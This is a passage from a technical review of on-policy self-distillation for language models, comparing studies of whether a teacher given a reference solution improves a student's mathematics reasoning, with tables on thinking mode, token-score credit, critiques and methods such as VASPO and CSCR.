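Qwen3 reasons at length before answering when its thinking mode is on, and may still show its steps when the mode is off. Zhao and colleagues turned this mode off for the student's rollouts but on for the teacher and the final tests. Their teacher therefore had two advantages over the student, since it saw the solution and used thinking mode, and a gain could come from either.

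For their 1.7B model, Ichihara and colleagues kept the teacher in thinking mode but did not show it the solution. The student averaged 41.0%, slightly more than the 40.5% it reached with a teacher that saw the solution. When the teacher saw only the final answer, the student averaged 39.4%. They also ran OPSD with the correct solution and thinking mode on for both teacher and student, so that the solution was the teacher's only advantage. The student then scored 49.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 49.9% before training and 55.4% when only the teacher had thinking mode on.

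Qiu and Agarwal tested this explanation most thoroughly in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (October 2026), an audit of OPSD. They trained the same three sizes of Qwen3 on 3,200 mathematics problems for 100 steps and repeated each main run with three random seeds. They tested the models on three years of AIME and two rounds of HMMT, and set thinking mode separately for the teacher, the rollouts and the tests.

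Turning on thinking mode raises scores far more than any training method described so far. Before training, the 8B model averaged 62.5% on the five competitions with thinking mode on and 18.4% with it off, and the 4B model averaged 60.4% and 16.1%. A teacher with thinking mode on is therefore much stronger than a student with it off, even though they have the same weights.

The next table compares an informed teacher with a problem-only teacher. In both cases, thinking mode is on for the teacher and off for the student's rollouts, as in Zhao and colleagues' method.

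| Tested with thinking mode | Model | Before training | Informed teacher | Problem-only teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1.7B | 8.7% | 8.5% | 9.9% |
| Off | 4B | 16.1% | 28.7% | 43.9% |
| Off | 8B | 18.4% | 36.1% | 44.7% |
| On | 1.7B | 36.3% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| On | 4B | 60.4% | 60.3% | 61.0% |
| On | 8B | 62.5% | 64.6% | 64.5% |

The largest improvements in the table, 27.8 and 26.3 points, came from teachers that had seen no solution. For the 4B student, showing the teacher the solution cut the gain by more than half. Qiu and Agarwal also mixed the weights of the two trained 4B students in different proportions. With thinking mode off, accuracy was lower at the end of the range for the student whose teacher had seen the solution than at the end for the student whose teacher had seen only the problem.

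The lower half of the table uses Zhao and colleagues' test method. The informed teacher's gains there of 5.3, −0.2 and 2.1 points are close to the 5.4, 0.2 and 1.6 they reported, so Qiu and Agarwal seem to have reproduced the original method faithfully. But at 4B and 8B, the problem-only teacher did just as well.

The effect of the mode is even clearer in the opposite pairing, where the teacher had thinking mode off and the student wrote its rollouts with it on. Accuracy in thinking mode fell from 36.3% to 1.3% for the 1.7B model, from 60.4% to 27.6% for the 4B model and from 62.5% to 53.5% for the 8B model, even though every teacher had the right solution in its prompt.

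Qiu and Agarwal call the pattern "reasoning arbitrage". They suggest that training makes some of the behaviour of thinking mode available when the mode is off, but they have not established the mechanism. If so, the student learns to do something its weights could already do. The best student in the upper half of the table scores 44.7%, well below the 62.5% that the untrained 8B model scores with thinking mode on. The training may still be useful to a developer who wants better direct answers, but that is different from learning new mathematics from worked solutions.

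These experiments also show that relying on single runs is risky. The 8B model trained with an informed teacher and tested with thinking mode off gained 17.7 points on average, but the 95% interval across the three seeds ran from 14.1 to 24.3. The ten-point advantage that Ichihara and colleagues found for unrelated solutions at 8B is no larger than the width of that interval.

### When teacher and student see the same thing

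The two papers appear to disagree about a teacher that sees only the problem and runs in the same mode as the student. Such a teacher starts with the same weights and input as the student, so the two should give identical probabilities, making both the divergence between them and its gradient zero. Qiu and Agarwal reason that no update occurs with thinking mode on for both. Ichihara and colleagues ran the 4B model with thinking mode off for both, and accuracy fell from 18.7% to 0.8%.

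The difference in mode cannot explain the collapse, since the argument for no update holds in either mode. Ichihara and colleagues give no cause for it, but their appendices describe one way in which the inputs might have differed. To process several problems at once, their program padded the shorter prompts with blank tokens, separately for the student and the teacher. This can shift the position from which each copy scores the response. But prompts with the same wording would receive the same padding, so this could matter only if the wording differed. The researchers repeated their main comparison with the blank tokens moved to the front, where they no longer separate the prompt from the response, and the unrelated solutions still did better than the right ones. That repeat did not include the problem-only teacher.

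A more likely cause is the cap on how much each vocabulary entry can contribute to the divergence. Qiu and Agarwal set it to 0.05 throughout. Ichihara and colleagues used 0.000001 for the 4B model, the value in the script Zhao and colleagues released for that size with thinking mode off. A cap this small can turn a rounding error into a large push in the wrong direction.

Suppose the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.500 each, and a tiny numerical difference leaves the student at 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second. The first token contributes about 0.001 to the forward KL. A cap of 0.05 leaves this term unchanged, and training raises the first token's logit by 0.001, back towards the teacher. A cap of 0.000001 makes the term a constant, with no gradient. Only the second token's term then affects training, and it lowers the first token's logit by 0.25. This moves the student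 further from the teacher, and the change is about 250 times as large as the correction it should have received.

This follows from the published formula, but neither paper tests it as an explanation. It would require a small initial difference between the two copies, which can easily arise when a program computes their probabilities separately.

If it is right, it also affects how to read Ichihara and colleagues' other results at 4B and 8B, where the caps were 0.000001 and 0.0000001. Caps this small remove nearly every term through which the teacher can directly raise a token's probability, so the student may not have been imitating the teacher in any ordinary sense. This could help explain another mismatch between the papers. With thinking mode off throughout and the right solution in the teacher's prompt, Ichihara and colleagues found gains of 4.4 points at 4B and 10.7 at 8B, while Qiu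 and Agarwal, with the larger cap, found losses of about one point at both sizes. However, the two papers also used different training code and partly different competitions.

The safest evidence from Ichihara and colleagues is therefore their 1.7B comparison, where they too set the cap to 0.05. There, the student did about equally well whether the teacher saw the right solution, an unrelated one or none.

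### From the solution to the student

To find out why the right solution adds so little, Qiu and Agarwal looked for the stage at which its value is lost. For a student to benefit, the teacher must be able to use the solution (Source), and the solution must improve the probabilities that the teacher assigns (Encoding). The student must then learn from those probabilities (Transmission) and apply what it has learned when it writes without help (Expression).

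The teacher can use the solution. For each model, Qiu and Agarwal collected difficult problems that the model had failed in all 12 attempts: 111 for the 1.7B model, 44 for the 4B and 35 for the 8B. They then had the teacher answer these problems with different prompts. In a second test, they took 50 of each model's failed attempts, cut them off just after the first mathematical error and had the teacher continue from there. Two other language models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, located the errors and graded the results.

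| Test | Teacher's prompt | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving hard problems | Problem only | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| | With another problem's solution | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| | With the right solution | 40.5% | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Recovering from an error | Problem only | 48.5% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| | With another problem's solution | 41.5% | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| | With the right solution | 74.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

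Some of the success on hard problems came from copying. A third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the supplied solution, and fewer than half gave a derivation that stood on its own. Even allowing for this, the right solution made the teacher far better at the task, while an unrelated one didn't help or made it worse. Yet in Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, teachers given unrelated solutions trained students as well as teachers given the right ones. A teacher's ability to solve a problem is evidently a poor predictor of how much its probabilities will help a student.

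One reason may be that a teacher can recover from an error without detecting it, by solving the problem again from the solution. Qiu and Agarwal took 200 failed attempts per model, cut each one off at two points, before and after the error, and asked the teacher whether the work so far contained a mistake. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty passages, and it judged both versions of an attempt correctly in only 6.5% to 13.0% of cases. The 4B and 8B teachers flagged fewer errors with the solution than without it.

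These figures somewhat overstate the failure, because between 3% and 21% of the responses were marked wrong for not being in the required format. The test also requires a verdict in words, while OPSD uses only the teacher's token probabilities. A model might assign a low probability to a wrong step and still fail to report it when asked.

Encoding examines the probabilities directly. Adding the solution increased the divergence between teacher and student in all 12 combinations of model size and thinking mode, so it clearly changed the training signal. But a bigger change in the signal did not mean a bigger improvement. The increase in divergence was almost twice as large on text written in thinking mode as on text written without it, yet the large gains came from training on text written without thinking mode.

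If the signal tracked correctness, the informed teacher should diverge from the student more on wrong responses than on right ones. Qiu and Agarwal tested this with the AUC, here the chance that a random correct response has lower divergence than a random incorrect one. In most settings it stayed close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The 4B model did better for a while on responses written with thinking mode off, but the advantage faded with further training. As Qiu and Agarwal acknowledge, an average over 512 tokens is a crude measure. It could hide useful feedback at a few important positions.

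They therefore ran a more local test. Starting just before a known error, the student wrote four possible continuations of 128 tokens. One rule selected the continuation with the highest average log-probability under the student, and the other selected the one with the highest average token score from the informed teacher. They then completed each selected continuation four times and measured how often it led to a correct answer. At 1.7B, the teacher's choices succeeded 63.1% of the time and the student's 57.4%. The rates were 74.3% and 73.7% at 4B, and 79.3% and 80.5% at 8B. On a second dataset, the teacher's choices had no reliable advantage at any size.

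In Transmission, Qiu and Agarwal trained each model for about 16 passes over small sets of questions that it had either failed in all 12 attempts or solved in only one to five. The teacher had the solutions and used thinking mode. With the student's thinking mode off, the share of the always-failed questions that it solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 25 to 48 percentage points. The student had trained on these same questions, and some had probably entered the group through bad luck or grading errors.

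A stricter set contained only questions where both judges had confirmed that all 16 attempts failed. After the same amount of training, the students answered 3.2% to 7.2% of these correctly with thinking mode off. The same trained models scored 61.7% to 78.2% with it on. The ability was present in the weights, but training had not made it available with thinking off. However, the sets were tiny, with only 11 questions for the 8B model, so 16 passes took only 6 to 30 training steps.

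Ichihara and colleagues saw a similar limit on competition problems. Before OPSD, their 1.7B model failed 22 of 90 problems in all 48 attempts. After OPSD, it tried each of those 22 problems another 48 times and was right in three of more than a thousand attempts. Most of its gain came on problems it had already solved some of the time. The 4B model, tested with thinking mode off, did make progress on problems it had never solved, but it may already have been able to solve many of them in thinking mode.

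Expression is the stage with the least evidence. GPT-5.6-Sol marked an error in each attempt from a set of failures and wrote an instruction for fixing it. The informed teacher used the marked error and the instruction to write a correction, and Qiu and Agarwal kept the corrections that were right and self-contained. They replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the OPSD updates with ordinary fine-tuning on these corrections, using 4B and 8B models.

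The more corrections the students trained on, the better they predicted new ones. But when they had to continue from an error themselves, all three versions did worse than ordinary OPSD. Training only on corrections also lowered average accuracy on the five competitions by 7.3 points at 4B and 2.4 points at 8B, relative to the untrained models. The experiment had little room to show an improvement, since it held out only 25 questions at one size and 20 at the other, and the untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of them.

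### Where the solution did help

Giving the teacher the solution helped in at least one comparison. In Qiu and Agarwal's tests with thinking mode on, the 1.7B student reached 41.6% with an informed teacher and 39.0% with a problem-only one, and the intervals around the two gains do not overlap. Ichihara and colleagues found no such difference for the same model and mode, but they ran each condition once, while Qiu and Agarwal ran each three times. The 1.7B student was the smallest model, and also the one for which using the informed teacher's token scores led to better continuations, so it may benefit most from a solution.

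The informed teacher's students were also ahead early in training. After 20 steps, with thinking mode off, they scored 1.0 to 1.9 points higher than the problem-only teacher's students at all three sizes. The help was weak, because both groups were doing worse than before training and the informed teacher's students had only lost less.

The solution's effect is clearest when teacher and student both use thinking mode, because the solution is then the teacher's only advantage and any change must come from it. Training with the solution for about 16 passes over the same questions raised accuracy on those questions by 2.8 to 7.4 points. On the five competitions, though, standard OPSD in this setting ended 2.4 to 3.3 points below the untrained models after its usual 100 steps. Purified OPSD, a variant that discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone, ended slightly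 above them.

Two other studies had similar findings, according to Qiu and Agarwal's summaries. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking privileged information in on-policy self-distillation*, found that students improved without the correct reference solution, and that on several tests they did better with another problem's solution than with the right one. XiuYu Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What does privileged information add to on-policy self-distillation?*, compared OPSD with matched training without a reference. When students wrote direct responses, a teacher in thinking mode with no reference accounted for much of the gain. The reference explained part of the improvement in some settings.

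All of these controls use mathematics problems, and most use Qwen3 models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Programming may be different. In the code experiments by Hübotter and colleagues, the student did much better when SDPO's teacher saw a successful rollout as well as program output, so the content of the prompt mattered. But both kinds of information were relevant to the problem, so the comparison doesn't show how well a successful program for a different problem would have worked.

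## Do the token scores track correct reasoning?

In the worked example, where the student has written "f′(x) = 6x +", the token "2" has a score of +0.85 because the solution in the prompt makes the teacher more likely to write it. The score measures this change in the teacher's prediction. It helps the student only if writing "2" also makes the student more likely to reach the right answer when it continues without the solution, so useful credit would measure the change in the student's chance of success.

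Ideally, a token's score would track its action value, the reinforcement learning term for the expected reward if the student writes that token next and then continues as usual. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the action value is the chance that the student answers correctly after writing the token.

### When a token score is a measure of success

There is one case in which a log-ratio of probabilities does rank tokens by action value. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, a study from Salesforce, use it to explain why token scores look plausible as credit. Imagine that the student continues many times from the same point in a response, and that someone sorts the continuations into successes and failures. Let q₁(v) be the share of the successes that begin with token v, and q₀(v) the share of the failures that do.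 Bayes' rule gives

q₁(v) / q₀(v) = [ P(success | v) / P(failure | v) ] · [ P(failure) / P(success) ]

Taking logs turns this into

log [ q₁(v) / q₀(v) ] = logit P(success | v) − logit P(success)

where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]. The logit rises with p, so a token with a higher chance of success always gets a higher score.

Suppose that 50 of 100 continuations succeed, and that 20 begin with v, of which 16 succeed. Then 16 of the 50 successes and 4 of the 50 failures begin with v, so q₁(v) is 0.32, q₀(v) is 0.08, and the log of their ratio is 1.39. The chance of success is 0.8 given v and 0.5 overall, so the right-hand side is logit(0.8) − logit(0.5), which is also 1.39. OPSD's score compares an informed distribution with the student's ordinary one. If the informed distribution were q₁, the score for v would be log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and the ranking of tokens would be the same.

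All of this requires q₁ and q₀ to be the student's own continuations, sorted by outcome. A model with a hint in its prompt instead predicts what is likely to follow a text that contains the hint, which doesn't sort the student's continuations by outcome. Its prediction can shift because of the hint's length, its layout or the numbers in it.

Every continuation either succeeds or fails, so the student's ordinary probability for a token is a weighted average of q₁ and q₀. If conditioning on success makes a token more probable, conditioning on failure must make it less probable. He, Wu and Wang (2026) in effect tested this directly in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*. They had Qwen3 models score each of 400 responses to 100 mathematics problems under two prompts. In one, they told the model that a verifier had found the final answer correct, and lavishly praised the reasoning. In the other,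 they told it that the answer was wrong and condemned the reasoning.

About a tenth of the tokens shifted noticeably under both prompts. Of these, 91% to 96% shifted in the same direction, which could not happen if the prompts produced the true success and failure distributions. Three other pairs of prompts, including one that paired a correct reference solution with an incorrect one, led to the same conclusion. Words such as "But", "So" and "Wait" shifted most, while digits and mathematical operators hardly shifted. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar pattern with their style words.

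Even a correct ranking falls short of what training would ideally have. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a score values every small shift of probability between tokens in proportion to its effect on success only if

score(v) = a + b · P(success | v), with b > 0

Here a and b may differ between positions, but must be the same for all tokens at one position. This condition is positive affine equivalence, and the ideal log-ratio usually fails it. For example, if three tokens have chances of success of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, moving two percentage points of probability from the middle token, one to each of the others, doesn't change the overall chance of success. But the logits of these chances are 0, 0.85 and 2.20, so the average score rises by 0.005 and training would favour the change. Such a score ranks the tokens correctly but exaggerates the lead of the best one.

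### A failure in mathematics

Whether a particular score is useful therefore has to be measured. Nguyen and colleagues average the token scores over each response and use the AUC to measure how well that average separates correct responses from incorrect ones. If a student has a 40% chance of solving a problem, the changes in its chance of success along the way must add up to +0.6 if it succeeds and −0.4 if it fails. A score that measured those changes exactly would separate correct from incorrect responses to the same problem without error. But a score could rank the tokens well at every position and still fail this test, because its scale might differ between positions and make the average meaningless. Nguyen and colleagues' claim that a score that fails the test cannot be ranking individual tokens correctly is therefore too strong.

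The main experiment trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2025. For each rollout, another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, received the problem, the reference solution and the student's attempt, and wrote one helpful explanation and one plausible but incorrect one. Each token's score was the log of the probability the teacher gave it with the helpful explanation in the prompt, minus the log of the probability with the incorrect explanation in the prompt. This contrast comes from an earlier method called RLCSD.

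The AUC for separating correct from incorrect responses by token score was 0.505, about chance, with a 95% interval from 0.483 to 0.524. Adjusting for response length lowered it to 0.474, so incorrect responses tended to score slightly higher. An external judge that compared two solutions picked the better one in 51 of 54 cases, so the information needed to do better was available.

A simpler score, which compared the teacher that saw the helpful text with the student, averaged −0.033 for correct responses and −0.050 for incorrect ones. A negative average is normal for text the student sampled, since with a fixed hint it is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Nguyen and colleagues instead read it as evidence that the score wrongly penalizes correct work. The gap between the two groups is more informative, and it was only 0.017.

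Feedback of this kind may be circular. If a critique describes a particular rollout, the teacher may give that rollout's tokens a high probability because the critique mentions the same things, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by scoring each rollout with feedback written about a different rollout for the same problem, and found no stable relationship between these scores and correctness. Feedback about the same rollout gave an AUC of 0.588. With feedback about another rollout, one version gave 0.512 and a second gave 0.416, although the second rose to 0.587 when they compared only responses to the same problem.

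They then trained the model with GRPO alone and with five ways of adding the token score to GRPO's advantage. All six runs started from the same model and used the same problems. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 over four responses per problem, at the last checkpoint all the runs shared.

| What training used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 64.2% |
| Plus token scores, reduced where the model is confident | 33.9% |
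| Plus token scores, with extreme values clipped | 27.5% |
| Plus token scores, with both adjustments | 30.0% |
| Plus token scores and a penalty for drifting from the original model | 24.2% |
| Plus token scores and part of that penalty | 25.0% |

The smallest loss was 30 points, with a 95% interval of 18 to 43. Unfinished responses do not explain the losses, because the GRPO model ran out of space in 23% of its responses and still did far better than the other models, which nearly always finished.

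It is less clear why a nearly random score should do so much damage. The first three variants kept the score between −0.5 and +0.5 and did not let it reverse the sign of GRPO's advantage. Random noise of that size might also be harmful, but none of the runs added plain noise for comparison. The contrast between the two explanations in the teacher's prompts may also have rewarded a writing style, because the helpful one hid certain numbers and often gave formatting advice, while the incorrect one stated its numbers. Each method had only one training run.

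In a separate run, 57% to 71% of the total size of the token advantages fell on the tenth of positions where the student was most uncertain about the next token. This is partly because the program subtracts the average score at each position, weighted by the student's probabilities. If the student gives its chosen token a probability of 0.99, that token supplies nearly all of the average, so the subtraction leaves only 1% of the gap between its score and the average score of the alternatives. The student has real choices to make at uncertain positions, so the concentration would be useful if the scores there were informative. With an AUC near 0.5, however, the scores are a poor signal, and most of their weight falls where the student's choices are easiest to change.

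### A success in biology

The same check gave a very different result when Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on biology questions. The teacher's only privileged information was a sentence stating the correct answer.

| | Thinking mode off | Thinking mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 31.5% | 26.25% |
| Accuracy after 100 steps | 58.25% | 54.25% |
| AUC of the average token score | 0.924 | 0.813 |
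| AUC after subtracting the average at each position | 0.751 | 0.626 |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 26.8% to 28.0%, but these are percentage points. Relative to where it started, accuracy roughly doubled.

Nguyen and colleagues propose using the AUC as a screen before training on a score. This is sensible and takes little compute, but the evidence that the AUC predicts success comes from two settings that also differ in model, training method, subject and type of hint. The biology experiment also had no GRPO run for comparison. Hübotter and colleagues found that GRPO did better than SDPO on biology, so a high AUC does not imply that token scores are the best training signal.

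A high AUC may also come from the final answer rather than the reasoning. A teacher that has been told the answer will give a high probability to a response that ends by stating it, so a few tokens near the end could separate right responses from wrong ones. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that fits this explanation. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the teacher's signal whether a response to a mathematics problem was correct. Its AUC was between 0.57 and 0.65 when the teacher's prompt contained the full reference solution, and between 0.69 and 0.85 when it contained only the final answer. The full solution made the signal less informative about correctness, even though it includes the answer. They also cite a study in which a teacher that saw only the final answer gave no signal at the intermediate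 steps, where a student most needs it.

### The signal at a known error

Because averages can hide a useful local signal, Maniparambil and colleagues also looked at the places where a response goes wrong. They collected failed attempts by Qwen3-1.7B and two Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) on math problems at two difficulty levels and on Knights and Knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which. A language model marked the faulty sentences, and an error counted only if GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 both accepted it. For the Olmo models, Claude Sonnet 5 also marked the errors, so GPT-5.2 was the only independent judge.

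If the signal is useful, the teacher's probabilities should change more just after an error than elsewhere (localization), and the student's faulty continuation should become less probable (correction). Maniparambil and colleagues measured both in the 20 tokens after the first error and compared them with similar stretches after sound sentences earlier in the same response. To remove the effect of having any solution in the prompt, they subtracted the signal produced by a solution to another problem.

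The table gives the range of results across the three models and three problem sets. Results are in standard deviations of the signal over the stretches of sound reasoning, so zero means the signal was no different at the error.

| What the teacher saw | Localization (should be positive) | Correction (should be negative) |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | −0.17 to +0.21 | −0.41 to +0.17 |
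| A critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.63 to +1.20 | −0.90 to −0.29 |
| A critique by the student model itself | +0.13 to +0.54 | −0.42 to −0.01 |

When the teacher's prompt included the reference solution, its token scores barely responded to errors, and no combination of model and task passed both tests. On the harder mathematics problems, the Qwen teacher made the student's faulty text more probable. A larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, did no better on the same responses. The scores also failed to separate correct from incorrect responses to the same problem: all twelve AUC intervals included 0.5. The intervals were wide because the comparison covered only 28 to 49 problems per task.

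### Writing a critique before scoring

Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the failure to the amount of work scoring involves. Finding a mistake means comparing the attempt with the solution, often over hundreds of sentences, to find the step where they conflict. A scoring pass only predicts next tokens, and nothing prompts the model to search for that step. In their method, a model first uses the problem, the attempt and the reference solution to write a critique that quotes each faulty sentence and explains the error. The teacher then scores the attempt with the critique in its prompt instead of the solution.

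In one puzzle, Liam makes a statement that is always true, but the student overlooked a "not" and concluded that the statement is always false and that Liam must be a liar. GPT-5.2's critique quoted the false step and the conclusion about Liam, and explained that the statement is true. Qwen3-1.7B's critique of its own attempt listed five fragments of its final answer as "errors" and then called each one correct.

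The table shows that GPT-5.2's critiques produced the signal that the reference solution did not. They also changed which tokens the teacher favored. At positions where the critique had a strong effect, the teacher's most probable token became a word of reconsideration, such as "Wait" or "However", 23.9% of the time after an error in a Knights and Knaves puzzle and 7.7% of the time after a sound sentence. With the reference solution, the rate was 4.9% in both cases. Such words also dominate the divergence in ordinary OPSD, but here they appeared where the student had a reason to reconsider. When Maniparambil and colleagues removed parts of the critiques, they found that the quotes mostly helped locate errors and the explanations mostly helped correct them.

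There is weaker support for their claim that the same model can find errors when it writes a critique, even though it cannot when it scores tokens. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a marked error in 57% to 67% of Qwen3-1.7B's attempts, but Qwen3-1.7B did so in only 18% to 21% of its own. Its attempts were about 500 sentences long and a critique could contain five quotes, so quotes chosen at random would come that close to a single error about 10% of the time. On the mathematics problems, the correction signal from its own critiques was indistinguishable from zero. This agrees with Qiu and Agarwal's finding that small informed teachers miss most errors when asked about them directly. The larger Olmo models' critiques gave a clearer signal, at least for locating errors.

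A check against human-marked errors in solutions by two Qwen2.5 models gave mixed results. GPT-5 critiques again localized the errors much better than reference solutions did. For the general-purpose model, the critiques were also more corrective (−0.55 against −0.34). For the mathematics model, the reference solutions were more corrective (−0.26 against +0.13), and the critiques became corrective only after Maniparambil and colleagues left out the tokens that the critiques quoted. Quoting a faulty sentence in the prompt probably makes the model more likely to repeat it.

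They also trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for 100 steps on 320 puzzles with four to eight characters, and tested it on puzzles with nine to eleven. The critic here was GPT-5-mini or the student itself.

| Training signal | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
| GRPO with a critique | 56.4% |
| RLCSD with a reference solution | 56.7% |
| RLCSD with a reference solution, plus the student's own critique | 59.3% |
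| RLCSD with a reference solution, plus GPT-5-mini's critique | 60.6% |

The critique improved GRPO by 5.5 points, while scores based on the reference solution improved it by 5.8, even though such scores had shown no ability to find errors. Either the student can benefit from something other than well-placed corrections, as the experiments with unrelated solutions suggest, or the measurements miss some of what the reference provides. The student's own critiques were nearly as helpful as GPT-5-mini's and took up only 6% of the time for each training step.

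### Predicting the student's success

RLSD, a method from early 2026, takes a different approach to the problem. It uses GRPO, with the outcome reward setting the direction of each update and the teacher adjusting only its size. Other groups' comparisons are not encouraging. In tests by He and colleagues, RLSD averaged 0.4 points below plain GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points below it on a 4-billion-parameter one.

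Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VASPO*, put the solution to another use. Their method builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm in which a separate model called a critic (unrelated to the critiques above) predicts the reward from an unfinished response. In VASPO, the critic sees the reference solution. What it must predict is whether the student, which sees no solution, will finish correctly. The advantage of the token at position t is

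A_t = G − V(x, z, y_<t)

where G is 1 if the finished response is correct and 0 if not, and V is the critic's prediction from the problem x, the solution z and the tokens written so far.

Suppose the critic puts the chance of success at 0.3, and the student then writes a token that raises it to 0.5. The token's advantage is +0.7 if the response succeeds and −0.3 if it fails. Over many continuations, half of which succeed, the average is +0.2, which equals the increase in the chance of success. The estimate from a single response is noisy, and a bad step still gets a positive value if the response happens to end well. But the advantage does estimate the change in the chance of success, which a token score does not. If the critic's prediction is wrong, the error shifts the advantage of every possible token at that position by the same amount, so it doesn't favour one token over another. The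 solution helps reduce the noise, while the link to success comes from G.

VASPO still uses the informed teacher, but only to adjust the size of some updates. When a token's advantage is positive and the teacher and student clearly disagree, VASPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of their probabilities, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. The teacher can therefore change an update by at most 20% and can never reverse it.

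Wu and colleagues report average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.8% | 29.8% |
| OPSD | 34.8% | 23.7% |
| PPO | 50.6% | 31.6% |
| RLSD | 50.9% | 32.5% |
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 51.6% | 32.3% |
| VASPO | 53.2% | 33.4% |

VASPO beats PPO by 2.6 points on the first model and 1.8 on the second, and it beats the best alternative by 1.6 and 0.9. When Wu and colleagues removed the teacher's adjustment and kept the informed critic, the Qwen model's average on four of the mathematics sets fell by only 0.5 points and was still 2.2 points above PPO. On Knights and Knaves puzzles, however, the teacher contributed more than the critic, 1.2 points compared with 0.5.

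With the solution, the critic's predictions were more accurate overall than an ordinary critic's, but they were worse early in a response and better only towards the end. Its stated probabilities also matched the actual success rates less well. Late in a response, a critic can check the student's work against the solution, but there is little to check during the early steps, which set the direction of the attempt.

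### Reducing credit where the context matters most

He and colleagues, who had found that opposite verdicts moved most affected tokens the same way, drew a more radical conclusion. Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR), ignores the direction of the shifts and treats a large shift as a reason to give a token less credit. For each token, it takes the larger of the two shifts under the "correct" and "incorrect" prompts, regardless of sign, and calls this the sensitivity s. The token's weight is 1 if s is below 0.05, and otherwise

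w = 1 − 0.2 · (1 − exp[ −10 · (s − 0.05) ])

A token with a sensitivity of 0.15 gets a weight of 0.87, and no weight falls below 0.8. CSCR then rescales the weights to average 1 over the response and multiplies each token's GRPO advantage by its weight. Only the outcome reward determines whether a token becomes more or less probable, and neither prompt contains the answer.

Across five mathematics competitions, CSCR averaged 53.7% on Qwen3-1.7B and 73.3% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 49.0% and 71.2% for GRPO. It also scored higher than OPSD, SDPO and three mixed methods on every competition. OPSD averaged less than the untrained models at both sizes.

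He and colleagues also tested using the direction of the shifts to decide whether training should raise or lower a token's probability. The teacher saw the correct answer, and wherever the token score was large, its sign replaced the sign of GRPO's advantage. This reversed the update for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but within about 30 updates the reward fell from roughly 0.8 to zero, and the model was filling its responses with words such as "the" and "but", repeated over and over.

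CSCR does not restore the link between token scores and success, because sensitivity doesn't measure whether a token helps. Sensitive tokens may not even deserve less credit. When He and colleagues raised the weights of those tokens by up to 20% instead of lowering them, the model still did better than with GRPO, though not as well as with CSCR's reduction. Lowering the weights by up to 50% made training collapse.

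## What goes wrong when the teacher knows what the student cannot?

An informed teacher can predict well and still be a poor guide, because the student has to reproduce its predictions without the teacher's information. Suppose factoring and completing the square both solve a problem, and the student cannot tell which method the stored solution uses. If it uses factoring, the teacher gives the token "factor" a probability of 0.9 and "complete" 0.1. If it uses completing the square, the probabilities are reversed. The student gets the same text in both cases, so it must give the same probabilities.

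### The best the student can do

If the two kinds of solution are equally common, the average forward KL is lowest when the student gives each token 0.5. Its divergence from the teacher is then about 0.37 whichever solution the teacher has seen, and further training cannot reduce it. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, and Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, both derive the general rule:

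E[ KL(p_T ‖ p_S) ] = E[ KL(p_T ‖ p̄) ] + E[ KL(p̄ ‖ p_S) ]

Here p_T is the teacher's prediction, p_S is the student's, and p̄ is the teacher's prediction averaged over the material hidden from the student. The student's probabilities appear only in the last term, so the best it can do is match p̄. The term before it is the mutual information between the hidden material and the teacher's next token, which measures how much the token depends on that material. With reverse KL, the best the student can do is match a normalized geometric mean of the teacher's predictions, which also cannot vary with the hidden material.

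It is less clear how much of a reference solution is hidden in this sense. The final answer to a math problem follows from the problem, so a strong enough student could work it out. Datasets also tend to store one solution per problem, which a student could memorize over many passes. Yang and colleagues argue that the solution is still uncertain, because a problem usually has several valid solutions and the student cannot tell from the problem which one the teacher has.

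Averaging can preserve the useful signal. Feng and colleagues prove that if the teacher's predictions on average shift probability towards tokens with a higher action value for the student, the student keeps the full benefit of that shift. Suppose the student succeeds 70% of the time after "factor" and 30% after "complete", and that three quarters of the solutions use factoring. The teacher's average prediction for "factor" is then 0.70. If the student raises its probability of choosing "factor" from 0.50 to 0.70, its chance of success rises from 50% to 58%, even though it never learns which solution the teacher saw.

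### A perfect teacher with nothing to teach

Feng and colleagues also construct a task in which the teacher always succeeds but the student learns nothing. A response is a string of T bits, and it succeeds if all the bits are equal. The student picks each bit by a fair coin flip, so its chance of success is 2/2^T, or 1 in 512 for T = 10.

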